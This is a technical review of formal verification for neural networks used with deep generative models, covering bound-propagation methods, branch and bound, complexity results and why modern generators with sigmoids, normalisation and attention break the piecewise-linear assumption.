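# Formal verification of deep generative models and the piecewise-linear restriction

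## Generative models and neural network verification

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that the network meets a stated requirement on every input in some set, whereas testing checks only a sample of that set. A deep generative model is a neural network that produces new data, most often images, resembling its training examples. Some research groups aim to prove properties of the generative model itself, while others use it to describe realistic inputs and then verify a second network on those inputs. Much of this work assumes that the networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into finitely many polyhedra and the network is an affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) on each of them. Many of the generative models in use do not satisfy that assumption.

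Neural network verification is a young field, even leaving generative models aside. It has had an annual competition since 2020. Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem.

### Variational autoencoders and adversarial networks

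A generator is a network that turns a latent vector, a fairly short list of numbers, into data such as an image. The space of these vectors, called the latent space, usually has far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels, which matters a good deal for verification.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, built the variational autoencoder from two networks that they trained together. The encoder takes an image x and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent dimension. The next step is to draw random noise ε from a standard normal distribution and form the latent vector z = μ + σ·ε. The decoder then turns z back into an image. Writing the random step this way keeps all the chance in ε, so the training algorithm can work out how a small change in μ or σ would alter the result. Training maximises the sum of two terms:

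log p(x|z) + ½ Σ (1 + log σ² − μ² − σ²)

The first term is large when the decoder reconstructs x well. The second reaches its maximum of zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, so it keeps the encodings close to a standard normal distribution. After training, one can generate a new image without the encoder by drawing z from that distribution and decoding it. The decoder outputs the parameters of a distribution (for a black-and-white image, the probability that each pixel is white), but verification can treat these numbers as the image, and the map from z to them is deterministic.

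The generative adversarial network dates from 2014 and has no encoder. It pairs a generator G with a discriminator D, a second network that takes an image and outputs the probability that the image came from the training data. Training adjusts D to raise the quantity

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

and adjusts G to lower it, where x is a training image, z is random noise and E is the average. Once training ends, only G is of interest. One practical difference from the autoencoder is that no network supplies the latent vector for a given photograph, so a user who wants one has to search for it.

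Both kinds of model have conditional versions, which give the user some control over the output. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, fed an extra input y to both the generator and the discriminator. Their handwritten-digit generator returned a 784-pixel image from a label from 0 to 9, which fixed the digit, and 100 random numbers, which varied the handwriting. Yang (2022), in *Training Latent Variable Models with Auto-encoding Variational Bayes*, derives the conditional variational autoencoder from the same training procedure as the ordinary one. The condition can also be an image, in which case the generator returns an altered version of it, such as the same street with fog.

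Kingma and Welling's decoder for black-and-white images and Mirza and Osindero's digit generator both end in a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. That range suits pixels, but the sigmoid is a smooth curve, so it doesn't satisfy the piecewise-linear assumption.

### The verification problem

Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the verification problem is to determine whether f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, equivalently define Y as the set of forbidden outputs and ask whether f(x) always stays outside it. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, combine the network and the requirement into a single function h and ask whether h(x)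 > 0 throughout X. For a classifier, h(x) can be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so h(x) > 0 throughout X means that the classifier chooses the correct class for every input in X.

In the most studied case, X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel. There are too many such images to test one by one. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, note that allowing just two values per pixel in a 784-pixel image of a digit gives 2⁷⁸⁴ images.

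A verifier is a program that attempts the proof. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates the requirement. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Completeness is computationally hard because computing exact output bounds is NP-complete even for ReLU networks. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could take several hours on a single example for a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons. Incomplete verifiers can handle much larger networks. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), Singh, Gehr and colleagues verified 97% of their test cases on a network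 of 88,500 hidden units, with ε at 0.1 and an average time of 133 seconds.

Scoring in the 2026 competition gives some idea of how the field weighs these properties. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must provide the input that causes it.

Many proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. DeepZ (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), both from Singh and colleagues, allow for rounding error so that their bounds still hold. The competition had the same problem with counterexamples. Its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both could count as right. Ladner and colleagues now require the input of every counterexample to satisfy the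 specification exactly.

### Bounds on a tiny network

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how verifiers arrive at their answers. It has two latent inputs, z₁ and z₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1. The first layer adds them up in two ways and applies ReLU, the function max(0, t), which gives an "image" of two pixels:

p = max(0, z₁ + z₂)
q = max(0, z₁ + 1.5)

A classifier then computes the margin m = q − p, and its answer is correct whenever m > 0. The property to prove is that m > 0 for every latent vector in the square. This property holds because the margin never falls below 0.5.

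The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound on each value through the layers. The sum z₁ + z₂ lies between −2 and 2, so p lies between 0 and 2. The sum z₁ + 1.5 lies between 0.5 and 2.5, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and q has the same range. These ranges guarantee only that the margin is at least 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so the proof fails. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic ignores that both pixels depend on z₁. The values q = 0.5 and p = 2 can't occur together, since the first requires z₁ = −1 and the second requires z₁ = 1.

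A zonotope keeps track of it. Each quantity becomes a constant plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. Here z₁ and z₂ can serve as the first two symbols. Affine layers are exact in this form. A ReLU is exact too if its input is always positive or always negative, but the input to p can have either sign. For an input t between l < 0 and u > 0, DeepZ replaces max(0, t) by

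λt + μ + μe, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

where e is a new noise symbol. (These letters have nothing to do with the μ of the autoencoder.) With l = −2 and u = 2, both λ and μ are 0.5. So p becomes 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.5 + 0.5e, and the margin becomes

m = 1 + 0.5z₁ − 0.5z₂ − 0.5e

The smallest value of this expression is −0.5. That is much better than −1.5, and still not enough.

CROWN, a method by Zhang and colleagues, instead uses linear bounds, enclosing each activation function between two straight lines. For an undecided ReLU, the upper line is u(t − l)/(u − l), here 0.5t + 1. The lower line is a·t, where a can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN takes a = 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which keeps the gap between line and function small. DeepPoly chooses between the same two lower lines by comparing the areas between each and the upper line. Keeping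 both lower lines would give tighter bounds, but the number of constraints could grow very quickly from layer to layer.

The method then starts from the output and substitutes lines layer by layer until only the inputs are left. In m = q − p, the pixel p has a minus sign, so a lower bound on m needs the upper line for p:

m ≥ (z₁ + 1.5) − (0.5(z₁ + z₂) + 1) = 0.5 + 0.5z₁ − 0.5z₂

Over the square this is at least −0.5, the same bound the zonotope gave. On larger networks, Singh and colleagues found DeepPoly more precise than their earlier zonotope system. Linear bounds are also quick to compute. CROWN could bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

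All three methods work with a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains every value the layer can produce. The methods are sound because a proof on the larger set also holds for the real network. A failure on the larger set, however, may be a spurious counterexample, which the real network does not produce. For example, the linear bound reaches −0.5 at z₁ = −1, z₂ = 1, where the upper line allows p = 1, but the real network gives p = 0 there and a margin of 0.5.

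### Splitting a ReLU

Branch and bound handles such failures by splitting the problem into cases. In the tiny network, only the ReLU that produces p is undecided, and the natural place to split is where its input z₁ + z₂ equals zero.

- If z₁ + z₂ ≥ 0, then p = z₁ + z₂ exactly, so m = (z₁ + 1.5) − (z₁ + z₂) = 1.5 − z₂, which is at least 0.5.
- If z₁ + z₂ ≤ 0, then p = 0 exactly, so m = z₁ + 1.5, which is also at least 0.5.

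The two cases cover the whole square, so the property holds. The proof relies on both the linear bounds and the split. Interval arithmetic would still fail in the first case, because it would again subtract a p of up to 2 from a q as low as 0.5.

On a real network the procedure is a loop, which Shi and colleagues describe in terms of a pool of open cases. The verifier takes a case from the pool, picks a neuron, splits its range in two and computes new bounds for each half. It discards any half whose bound is positive and returns any other half to the pool. The proof is complete when the pool is empty. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

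For ReLU networks, branch and bound can in principle always reach a definite answer. Once the verifier has fixed the sign of the input to every undecided ReLU, the network is affine on the remaining case, and a linear program can settle it exactly. The number of cases can reach 2ⁿ for n undecided ReLUs, so the method depends heavily on tight bounds and a good choice of which neuron to split. A sigmoid is still curved on both sides of a split, so sigmoid networks lack this guarantee. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

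### Two uses of a generator

The obvious way to apply verification to generative models is to verify the generator itself. X is then a region of latent space, usually a box, a ball or a line segment, and Y is a condition on the generated images. For example, one could check whether every image that the decoder produces from a small ball around the encoding of x stays within a given distance of x. The limitation is that Y must be stated mathematically in a form that a verifier can handle, which rules out conditions such as "looks like a face".

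The other use addresses a weakness in the usual description of X. A ball of pixel noise lets each pixel change independently by up to ε, whereas fog changes most of the picture at once, by large amounts and in a coordinated way. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, thick fog might raise a dark stretch of road from 0.1 to 0.6, so the ball would need a radius of 0.5 to include the foggy picture. But a ball that size around any image also contains the image with every pixel at 0.5. The balls around a stop sign and a speed-limit sign would therefore overlap, and no classifier could be right throughout both. A turned head is even harder to capture with a ball, because edges move and a pixel that showed dark hair may now show a bright wall.

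Some image changes, such as rotation, can be described by a formula. Singh and colleagues verified a digit classifier against rotations by dividing the range of angles into small intervals. But when a head turns in three dimensions, parts of the face come into view that are not in the photograph, and no formula applied to the pixels can supply them. Katz and colleagues similarly criticize earlier work on a camera-guided aircraft because its pixel noise did not cover changes in lighting or skid marks on the runway.

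A generator can stand in for the missing formula. Put G in front of the network f, so that the output of one is the input of the other, and verify f(G(z)) for all z in a latent region. The region now represents a set of realistic images, and the composition f∘G is simply a longer network, so existing verifiers apply to it as long as they can handle the layers of G. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use a conditional variational autoencoder and define the altered versions of an image x as

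S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are again the latent mean and standard deviation, and δ sets how much fog, blur or brightness the proof must cover. Because σ(x) scales z, the same δ can allow a larger change for one image than for another.

The tiny network already has this structure, with G outputting the two pixels and f outputting the margin. Verifying f alone over the pixel ranges p from 0 to 2 and q from 0.5 to 2.5 would include the image p = 2, q = 0.5, on which the classifier fails with a margin of −1.5. The generator never produces this image, since p = 2 requires z₁ = z₂ = 1, which makes q = 2.5.

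Composing the networks also reduces the number of inputs. The aircraft controller that Katz and colleagues studied takes a 128-pixel image. With a conditional generator in front, the combined network takes four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two latent variables. Some verification methods divide the input space into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so these methods are infeasible for 128 inputs but workable for four.

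The proof covers only the images that G can produce from the chosen region. If the training data contained no wet runways, a proof over f∘G will probably cover few, if any, images of them. Katz and colleagues therefore measure how far each training image lies from the nearest image the generator can make. G can also make the opposite error and produce a smear that no camera would record, which f then gets wrong. Wu and colleagues argue that this error is less of a problem because the failure comes with a concrete image, which a person can inspect to judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault.

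## Why piecewise-linear layers matter, and what current generators use instead

Isac, Zohar and colleagues note in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) that the first neural network verifiers dealt almost exclusively with piecewise-linear activation functions. This restriction was reasonable, but it excludes most generators in use today.

### Exact verification of a ReLU network

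A ReLU with input t and output y has two phases, one where t ≥ 0 and y = t, and one where t ≤ 0 and y = 0. Each phase is a pair of linear constraints, and the affine layers are also linear constraints. So a ReLU network, together with linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, can be written as a formula of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or".

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers handle formulas of this kind by combining a search over the "or"s with the simplex algorithm, which solves systems of linear inequalities. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the search in the plain version of this method can involve the same exponential number of cases as branch and bound.

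*Reluplex* (2017) reduced the problem by putting off the splits. The algorithm keeps a value for every variable and temporarily lets some ReLU outputs disagree with their inputs. Simplex first repairs the linear constraints, and then the algorithm repairs one of the mismatched ReLUs. This may break a linear constraint again, so the two steps repeat. If the values come to satisfy all the linear constraints and ReLUs, they are a real counterexample. Otherwise, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains, the solver can fall back on splitting a ReLU. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts the method to convolutional networks, notes that many ReLUs never need a split. Reluplex handled networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system that were about ten times larger than those earlier methods could handle.

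Integer programming offers another encoding. Suppose t lies between l < 0 and u > 0, and let a be a variable that can only be 0 or 1. The constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ t − l·(1 − a)

The constraints force y = t when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. A solver can then minimise a classifier's margin directly, and for the two-pixel network of the previous section it would return exactly 0.5. If the solver lets a take any value between 0 and 1, y can rise to 0.5t + 1 in that example, the upper line that CROWN used. Integer-programming solvers typically start from this looser problem and then branch on a.

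Both encodings give complete procedures, though not fast ones, because the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Membership in NP means that a "yes" answer (here, "a counterexample exists") comes with a short certificate that is quick to check. A list of the ReLU phases will do, since a linear program can then find the input. For the hardness half, Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, sets out a proof that turns a logic problem called 3SAT into a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "A or B or C" becomes

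1 − max(0, 1 − A − B − C)

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. A negated variable enters as 1 − A. The sum of k such clauses is a small ReLU network, and its output reaches k only if some choice of truth values satisfies the formula. (The inputs are real numbers between 0 and 1, so something must also hold them to the two ends. The expression max(0, ½ − A) + max(0, A − ½) equals ½ only at 0 and 1, so one can require that value.) A fast verifier would therefore also be a fast solver for 3SAT, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

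*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and identified the number of ReLUs as the source of the difficulty. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extended membership in NP to arbitrary piecewise-linear activations. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proved that reachability is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with at most four neurons in each layer.

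### Smooth activations and the exponential function

Splitting a sigmoid's input range narrows the gap between its bounds but never closes it. When the input lies between −2 and 2, the slope never falls below 0.105, so the curve stays between two parallel lines of that slope, one through each endpoint, that are 0.34 apart. After a split at zero, each half of the curve bends in only one direction, so a chord and a parallel tangent enclose it with a gap of less than 0.05. Splitting each half again reduces the gap to about 0.012.

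This is still good enough in most cases. If the margin is at least 0.1 throughout the latent region, finitely many splits will prove the property, and if the margin is clearly negative somewhere, a search will find a counterexample. But if the smallest margin is exactly zero, the property fails, possibly only at a single point with irrational coordinates. A search may never hit that point, and the lower bounds approach zero without ever proving or disproving the property.

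It is not known whether any algorithm can decide the verification problem for all networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a rarer activation called NLReLU, which is ln(1 + max(0, t)). Isac and colleagues proved that this question is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, which has been open since the 1950s. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers written with addition, multiplication and comparison. His open problem is whether such an algorithm still exists when the statements may also contain the exponential function.

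One direction of the proof is short. The equation y = σ(t), where σ is the sigmoid, says the same as

(eᵗ + 1)·y = eᵗ

so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also decide verification. The other direction has to express statements about exponentials as questions about networks, using only the activations. It rests on an identity for 0 < x < 1:

ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x)

Once the logarithm is available, multiplication follows from ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. An earlier theorem by Macintyre and Wilkie then reduces Tarski's problem to statements this construction can express.

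The identity needs NLReLU, which generators hardly ever contain. So for networks with only ReLU and sigmoid layers, the proof shows that a solution to Tarski's problem would be enough, but not that it is necessary. Isac and colleagues list a version without NLReLU as future work. Macintyre and Wilkie also showed that the answer to Tarski's question is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture is an unproved statement in number theory about algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by a new route, but still assumes the conjecture.

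*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) gives a result for a single hidden layer of sigmoids that does not depend on the conjecture. It rescales the inputs so that all the weights in the exponents become whole numbers. Each exponential is then a product of whole-number powers of e^y₁, e^y₂ and so on, where y₁ and y₂ are the rescaled inputs. Treating e^y₁, e^y₂ and so on as the variables leaves only polynomials, so Tarski's algorithm applies. The method does not work with a second hidden layer, because the outputs of the first layer appear inside new exponentials.

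Ivanov and colleagues assume that eᵇ is rational for every bias b in the layer, and that the exponentials of the rescaled input limits are rational too. They call their assumptions mild, but a trained network, as stored, will practically never satisfy this one unless someone first adjusts its biases slightly, because a computer stores b as a rational number and eᵇ is irrational for every rational b except zero. Wu and colleagues add that the procedure is computationally prohibitive.

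Allowing a small error removes most of the theoretical difficulty. Bournez and colleagues consider a verifier with a tolerance δ, which must answer "yes" if some input brings the output within δ of the forbidden set and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Between the two, it may answer either way. This version of the problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh, GELU and Swish networks with six neurons per layer. In the worst case, approximate verification of smooth networks therefore belongs to the same complexity class as exact verification of ReLU networks, but this result is of little use for predicting running times on a real generator.

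Products fall between ReLUs and exponentials in how hard they are to verify. According to results by Wurm, collected by Bournez and colleagues, exact verification with a nonlinear polynomial activation is complete for a class called ∃R, whose typical problem is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Tarski's algorithm solves this problem, so it is decidable, but researchers generally expect it to be harder than NP. Multiplication matters because attention layers consist largely of it.

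### Which layers break the assumption

The table lists the operations a generator is likely to use. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and ε in the normalisation formulas is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

| Operation | What it computes | Piecewise linear? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected or convolutional layer | Wx + b | Yes (affine) |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, max pooling | The larger or largest of several affine functions | Yes |
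| Batch normalisation after training | γ(x − m)/√(v + ε) + β, with stored m and v | Yes (affine) |
| Layer or group normalisation | The same formula, with m and v computed from x | No |
| Sigmoid, tanh | An S-shaped curve | No |
| SiLU (also called Swish), GELU | t·σ(t), t·Φ(t) | No |
| Softmax | e^xᵢ divided by the sum of all e^xⱼ | No |
| Attention | softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V | No |
| One sampling step | x plus a multiple of the network's output | Only if the network is |

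Batch normalisation satisfies the piecewise-linear restriction once training is over, but layer and group normalisation do not. All three compute γ(x − m)/√(v + ε) + β, where m is a mean and v is a variance. During training, batch normalisation computes m and v from the current batch of images. Afterwards it uses stored averages, so everything in the formula except x is constant. Layer normalisation always computes m and v from the current input, across the features of one token or image, and group normalisation does so over groups of channels. For example, the values (a, −a) have mean 0 and variance a², so the first output (ignoring γ and β) is a/√(a² + ε), which is an S-shaped function of a.

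If a requirement limits each pixel separately, a verifier can remove a sigmoid at the end of the generator and adjust the limit to match. For example, σ(t) ≤ 0.8 exactly when t ≤ ln 4, about 1.39. The verifier can't remove the sigmoid this way if the pixels are fed into another network, or if the requirement combines several pixels, as a distance between two images does.

The encoder of a variational autoencoder usually involves an exponential too. It outputs log σ², which can be any real number, and the program then takes an exponential to recover the standard deviation σ. This makes no difference for the sets S(x) of Wu and colleagues, because the photograph x is fixed. μ(x) and σ(x) are therefore constants, and μ(x) + z·σ(x) is affine in z. The exponential would matter only in a proof that let the photograph vary.

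SiLU and GELU look like smoothed ReLUs, but they aren't monotone. SiLU falls to about −0.28 near t = −1.28, then rises. Because neither function is S-shaped, a method that relies on the sigmoid's shape won't cover them without changes.

Attention breaks the piecewise-linear assumption in several ways. The layer works on a list of tokens, vectors that each represent a patch of the image or a piece of a text prompt. Affine maps turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies every query by every key, and both depend on the input. Softmax then takes exponentials of these products and divides by their sum to get weights that add up to 1. Finally, the layer multiplies the values by these weights and adds the results. Splitting the ranges doesn't make the layer piecewise linear, because a product of two varying quantities is still curved on a smaller box.

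Diffusion models, in the last row of the table, start from random noise and run a denoising network repeatedly to turn the noise into an image. Repetition alone preserves piecewise linearity, because composing piecewise-linear functions gives another piecewise-linear function. But a ReLU network with n neurons run for T sampling steps behaves like a network with nT neurons, and relaxation errors can grow from step to step.

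Bournez and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether a fixed ReLU network of width 4, applied repeatedly to its own output, ever reaches a given set. The problem is NP-complete if the length of its description grows in proportion to the maximum number of steps. If the maximum can be written compactly, as in "10⁹", the problem is NEXP-complete, which is exponentially harder. With no maximum, it is undecidable. A sampler with a fixed, modest number of steps falls under the first case, so the problem is decidable there and the obstacle is size.

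### What image and video generators contain in 2026

Most large image and video generators now combine a variational autoencoder with a diffusion model. The diffusion model produces a latent tensor (an array of numbers) from noise, and the autoencoder's decoder turns it into an image. *Generative Models* (2026) reports that nearly all modern large-scale generators work in such a latent space. This space is smaller than the image space but still large. Stable Diffusion 1 represents a 512 × 512 colour image with 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, whereas Mirza and Osindero's digit generator uses 100 random numbers.

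The denoising network is usually a transformer, that is, a stack of blocks that alternate attention with small fully connected networks. *VIGOR* (2026) describes recent video diffusion models as predominantly transformers of this kind. Technical reports from the past two years give the details:

- The image generator in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) processes text and image tokens together. It applies layer normalisation throughout, except on queries and keys, where it uses a variant called RMSNorm that skips the subtraction of the mean. Its activation is SwiGLU, which multiplies a SiLU by a second affine function of the same input.
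- *Alice v1* (2026) describes a video generator with 14 billion parameters and 40 blocks. Each block contains attention among the video tokens, attention to the text, and a SiLU network.
- The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) adopts both the transformer design and the autoencoder of an earlier image generator, FLUX.1-dev.
- The model in the *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) also takes its autoencoder from the FLUX.1 family. The autoencoder has 0.08 billion parameters and the transformer 7.37 billion, so the decoder is a tiny part of the whole.
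- *Lumina-Video* (2025) adds extra normalisation layers to its transformer to keep training stable.

Many of these transformers use adaptive layer normalisation, which *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) writes as

(1 + γ)·LayerNorm(x) + β

where a small network computes γ and β from the sampling step and the prompt. If the prompt is fixed, γ and β are constants at each step, and only the layer normalisation itself is nonlinear. A proof over a range of conditions would also have to deal with the product of γ and the normalised input.

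Adversarially trained generators have also become more complex. *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (2025) trains a video generator against a discriminator, each a transformer with 8 billion parameters and 36 blocks.

The decoder alone is much smaller, but in Stable Diffusion's released code it contains group normalisation, SiLU and an attention layer, none of which is piecewise linear. It has no sigmoid at the output. The program clips the pixel values instead, and clipping is piecewise linear. The transformer also largely determines which latent tensors correspond to plausible pictures, so a box of tensors around a given one may contain many that the full system would never produce. Recent designs occasionally include a layer that suits a verifier. *DiffusionBench* (2026) notes that the autoencoder of FLUX.2 has a batch normalisation layer,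 which is affine once training ends.

Size would be a serious obstacle even if every layer were piecewise linear. In Alice v1, each block applies SiLU to 16,384 values per token, which adds up to 655,360 SiLU evaluations per token in one sampling step. That is more than seven times the number of hidden units in the large network that Singh and colleagues tested in 2018. LongCat-Image turns a 1,024 × 1,024-pixel image into 4,096 tokens. Each attention head compares every token with every other, so it computes about 16.8 million query-key products per layer.

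### Replacing curves with line segments

An obvious way around the restriction is to approximate each curve with line segments and give the result to a piecewise-linear verifier. How good the approximation is depends on the length of the segments. Let f be a smooth function on an interval from a to b of width h, let M be the largest absolute value of its second derivative there, and let e(t) be the difference between f and the chord joining its endpoints. Compare e with the parabola

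q(t) = ½M(t − a)(b − t)

Both e and q are zero at the endpoints. The second derivative of e − q is f″ + M, which is never negative, so e − q is convex and cannot rise above zero in between. By the same argument, e + q cannot fall below zero. The error therefore never exceeds the height of the parabola, which is h²M/8.

For the sigmoid, the maximum absolute second derivative, M, is 1/(6√3), or about 0.096. Segments of width 1 therefore give an error of at most 0.012, roughly three of the 255 steps in an 8-bit greyscale image. Keeping the error to about half a step requires segments of width 0.4, or about 30 segments to cover inputs from −6 to 6. The error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of segments, so adding segments is an efficient way to reduce it for a single neuron. To keep the proof sound, the verifier must allow the neuron's output y to lie anywhere within the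 maximum error of the chord.

The large number of neurons makes the computation heavy. A generator of 28 × 28 digit images has 784 output sigmoids, and even two segments per sigmoid allow 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations of segments. Wu and colleagues also worked with small colour images, which need 3,072 sigmoids.

Most of those combinations can never occur, because the latent space has so few dimensions. If the rest of the generator is affine on the region, each sigmoid switches segments along a line in a two-dimensional latent space, and 784 lines divide a plane into at most 307,721 pieces. In ten dimensions the limit is about 2 × 10²². A two-dimensional latent space therefore helps greatly and a ten-dimensional one much less, and the solver still has to determine which combinations are possible.

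*OVERT* (2021) applied this kind of approximation to systems with nonlinear dynamics that are controlled by a neural network. It encloses the nonlinear functions in piecewise-linear bounds, so the system, unrolled over a fixed number of time steps, becomes a mixed-integer program. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) extends this work with a different representation of the bounding sets.

These methods suit systems with a moderate number of curves. Ivanov and colleagues compared piecewise-linear approximation, solved as an integer program, with their own method on sigmoid controllers of increasing size. Their method uses the fact that the sigmoid satisfies the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ) to analyze the network with tools for differential equations. At similar precision, the integer program was faster on small and shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while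 that of their method grew linearly. On generators, Wu and colleagues found that adding fine segments everywhere at the start was much slower than adding them only where a failed proof showed they were needed.

Attention would be worse still. A product can be reduced to two squares,

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

and segments can approximate each square. But a head with 4,096 tokens and 128-dimensional queries and keys would need about 4.3 billion squares for the query-key products alone.

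### Did earlier work exclude state-of-the-art generators?

Wu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that earlier work on verifying deep generative models had assumed piecewise-linear functions, which "precludes the use of state-of-the-art models". They were referring to two 2021 papers, the aircraft study by Katz and colleagues and one by Mirman and colleagues on certification with generative models. The statement is fair for those papers and for exact methods in general, because a solver that relies on splitting functions into linear pieces cannot do this with a sigmoid, which has none.

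That claim goes too far as a statement about verification as a whole. The linear bounds of CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) already covered sigmoids, as did a dual bound from 2018. Any of these methods could in principle have produced a sound bound on a generator with a sigmoid output followed by a classifier. The bound might have been too loose to prove much, as the gap of 0.34 in the earlier example suggests, but the methods would still have applied. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that several solvers could already handle sigmoids. They object that those solvers compute one relaxation and cannot refine it after a failure.

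Later work has also improved the single relaxation. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) derives a formula linking a tangent line's slope to its intercept, so an optimiser can adjust the slope to find the tightest linear bounds for each sigmoid taken separately. A gap remains between the lines and the curve, and only splitting or some other refinement can reduce it.

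The phrase "state-of-the-art models" is also out of date. Wu and colleagues' generators had ReLU hidden layers and a sigmoid output, which they called a typical architecture. A verifier that handles sigmoids perfectly could cover those generators, but it would still fail at the first attention layer of Qwen-Image-2.0 or Alice v1.

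## Tracing a line through latent space with ApproxLine

One of the two papers that Wu and colleagues criticized for assuming piecewise-linear functions verifies networks along a straight line in latent space. The 2020 version, *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev), introduced the method as ApproxLine. The published version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), has two more authors and calls the verifier GenProve.

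The line joins the encodings of two images. As a point moves along it, the decoder's output changes gradually from one image to the other, which is called latent interpolation. If the two images are a photograph of a face and its mirror image, the points in between tend to decode to the same head at intermediate angles. Proving that a classifier predicts the same class for every point on the line therefore shows that turning the head doesn't change the prediction, at least in the images the decoder generates.

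### Why convex relaxations struggle

Interval arithmetic, zonotopes and linear bounds all enclose the possible values of a layer in a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. At the decoder's output, this set must contain both end images and therefore also their pixel-by-pixel average. For a head turned left and the same head turned right, the average looks like a double exposure, and the decoder never produces it.

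Three pixels are enough to see how this can ruin a proof. Suppose the decoder draws a bright dot that moves from left to right, so its output goes in a straight line from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) and then in another to (0, 0, 1). A classifier that looks for a single dot computes the margin

m = |p₁ − p₃| + p₂ − 0.5

which a ReLU network can do, since |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t). On the first half of the path p₃ is 0 and p₁ + p₂ is 1, so m = 0.5. The second half is the mirror image, so m is 0.5 there too. But the average of the end images is (0.5, 0, 0.5), two dim dots with a gap between them, and its margin is −0.5. A verifier that encloses the decoder's outputs in one convex set and then passes that set to the classifier will fail here, even if the set is as small as possible. It doesn't help to record the position α on the line next to each image, because a convex set that contains (0, first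 image) and (1, last image) also contains (½, average).

The argument shows that a convex set must contain points such as the average of two bald heads, but a baldness detector may well give the right answer on that average. The argument also applies only to a single convex set. Cutting the dot's path in the middle leaves two straight pieces, each already convex. Branch and bound could similarly split the line through a real decoder's latent space into short pieces and relax each one separately. Mirman and colleagues do not report a comparison with a verifier that works this way.

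### Following the line exactly

ExactLine, which Sotoudeh and Thakur published in 2019, needs no relaxation. It starts from the segment between the encodings e₁ and e₂, the points e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁) for α from 0 to 1. An affine layer maps a segment to another segment, so ExactLine only has to compute the new endpoints.

A ReLU layer bends the segment wherever one of the segment's coordinates changes sign. If a coordinate goes from a to b, with opposite signs, the bend is a fraction a/(a − b) of the way along. ExactLine finds all these points and cuts the segment there. No coordinate changes sign within a piece, so the layer is affine on each piece, and the outputs at the endpoints again determine the outputs in between. Repeating this for every layer produces a chain of segments that is exactly the set of the network's outputs on the original segment.

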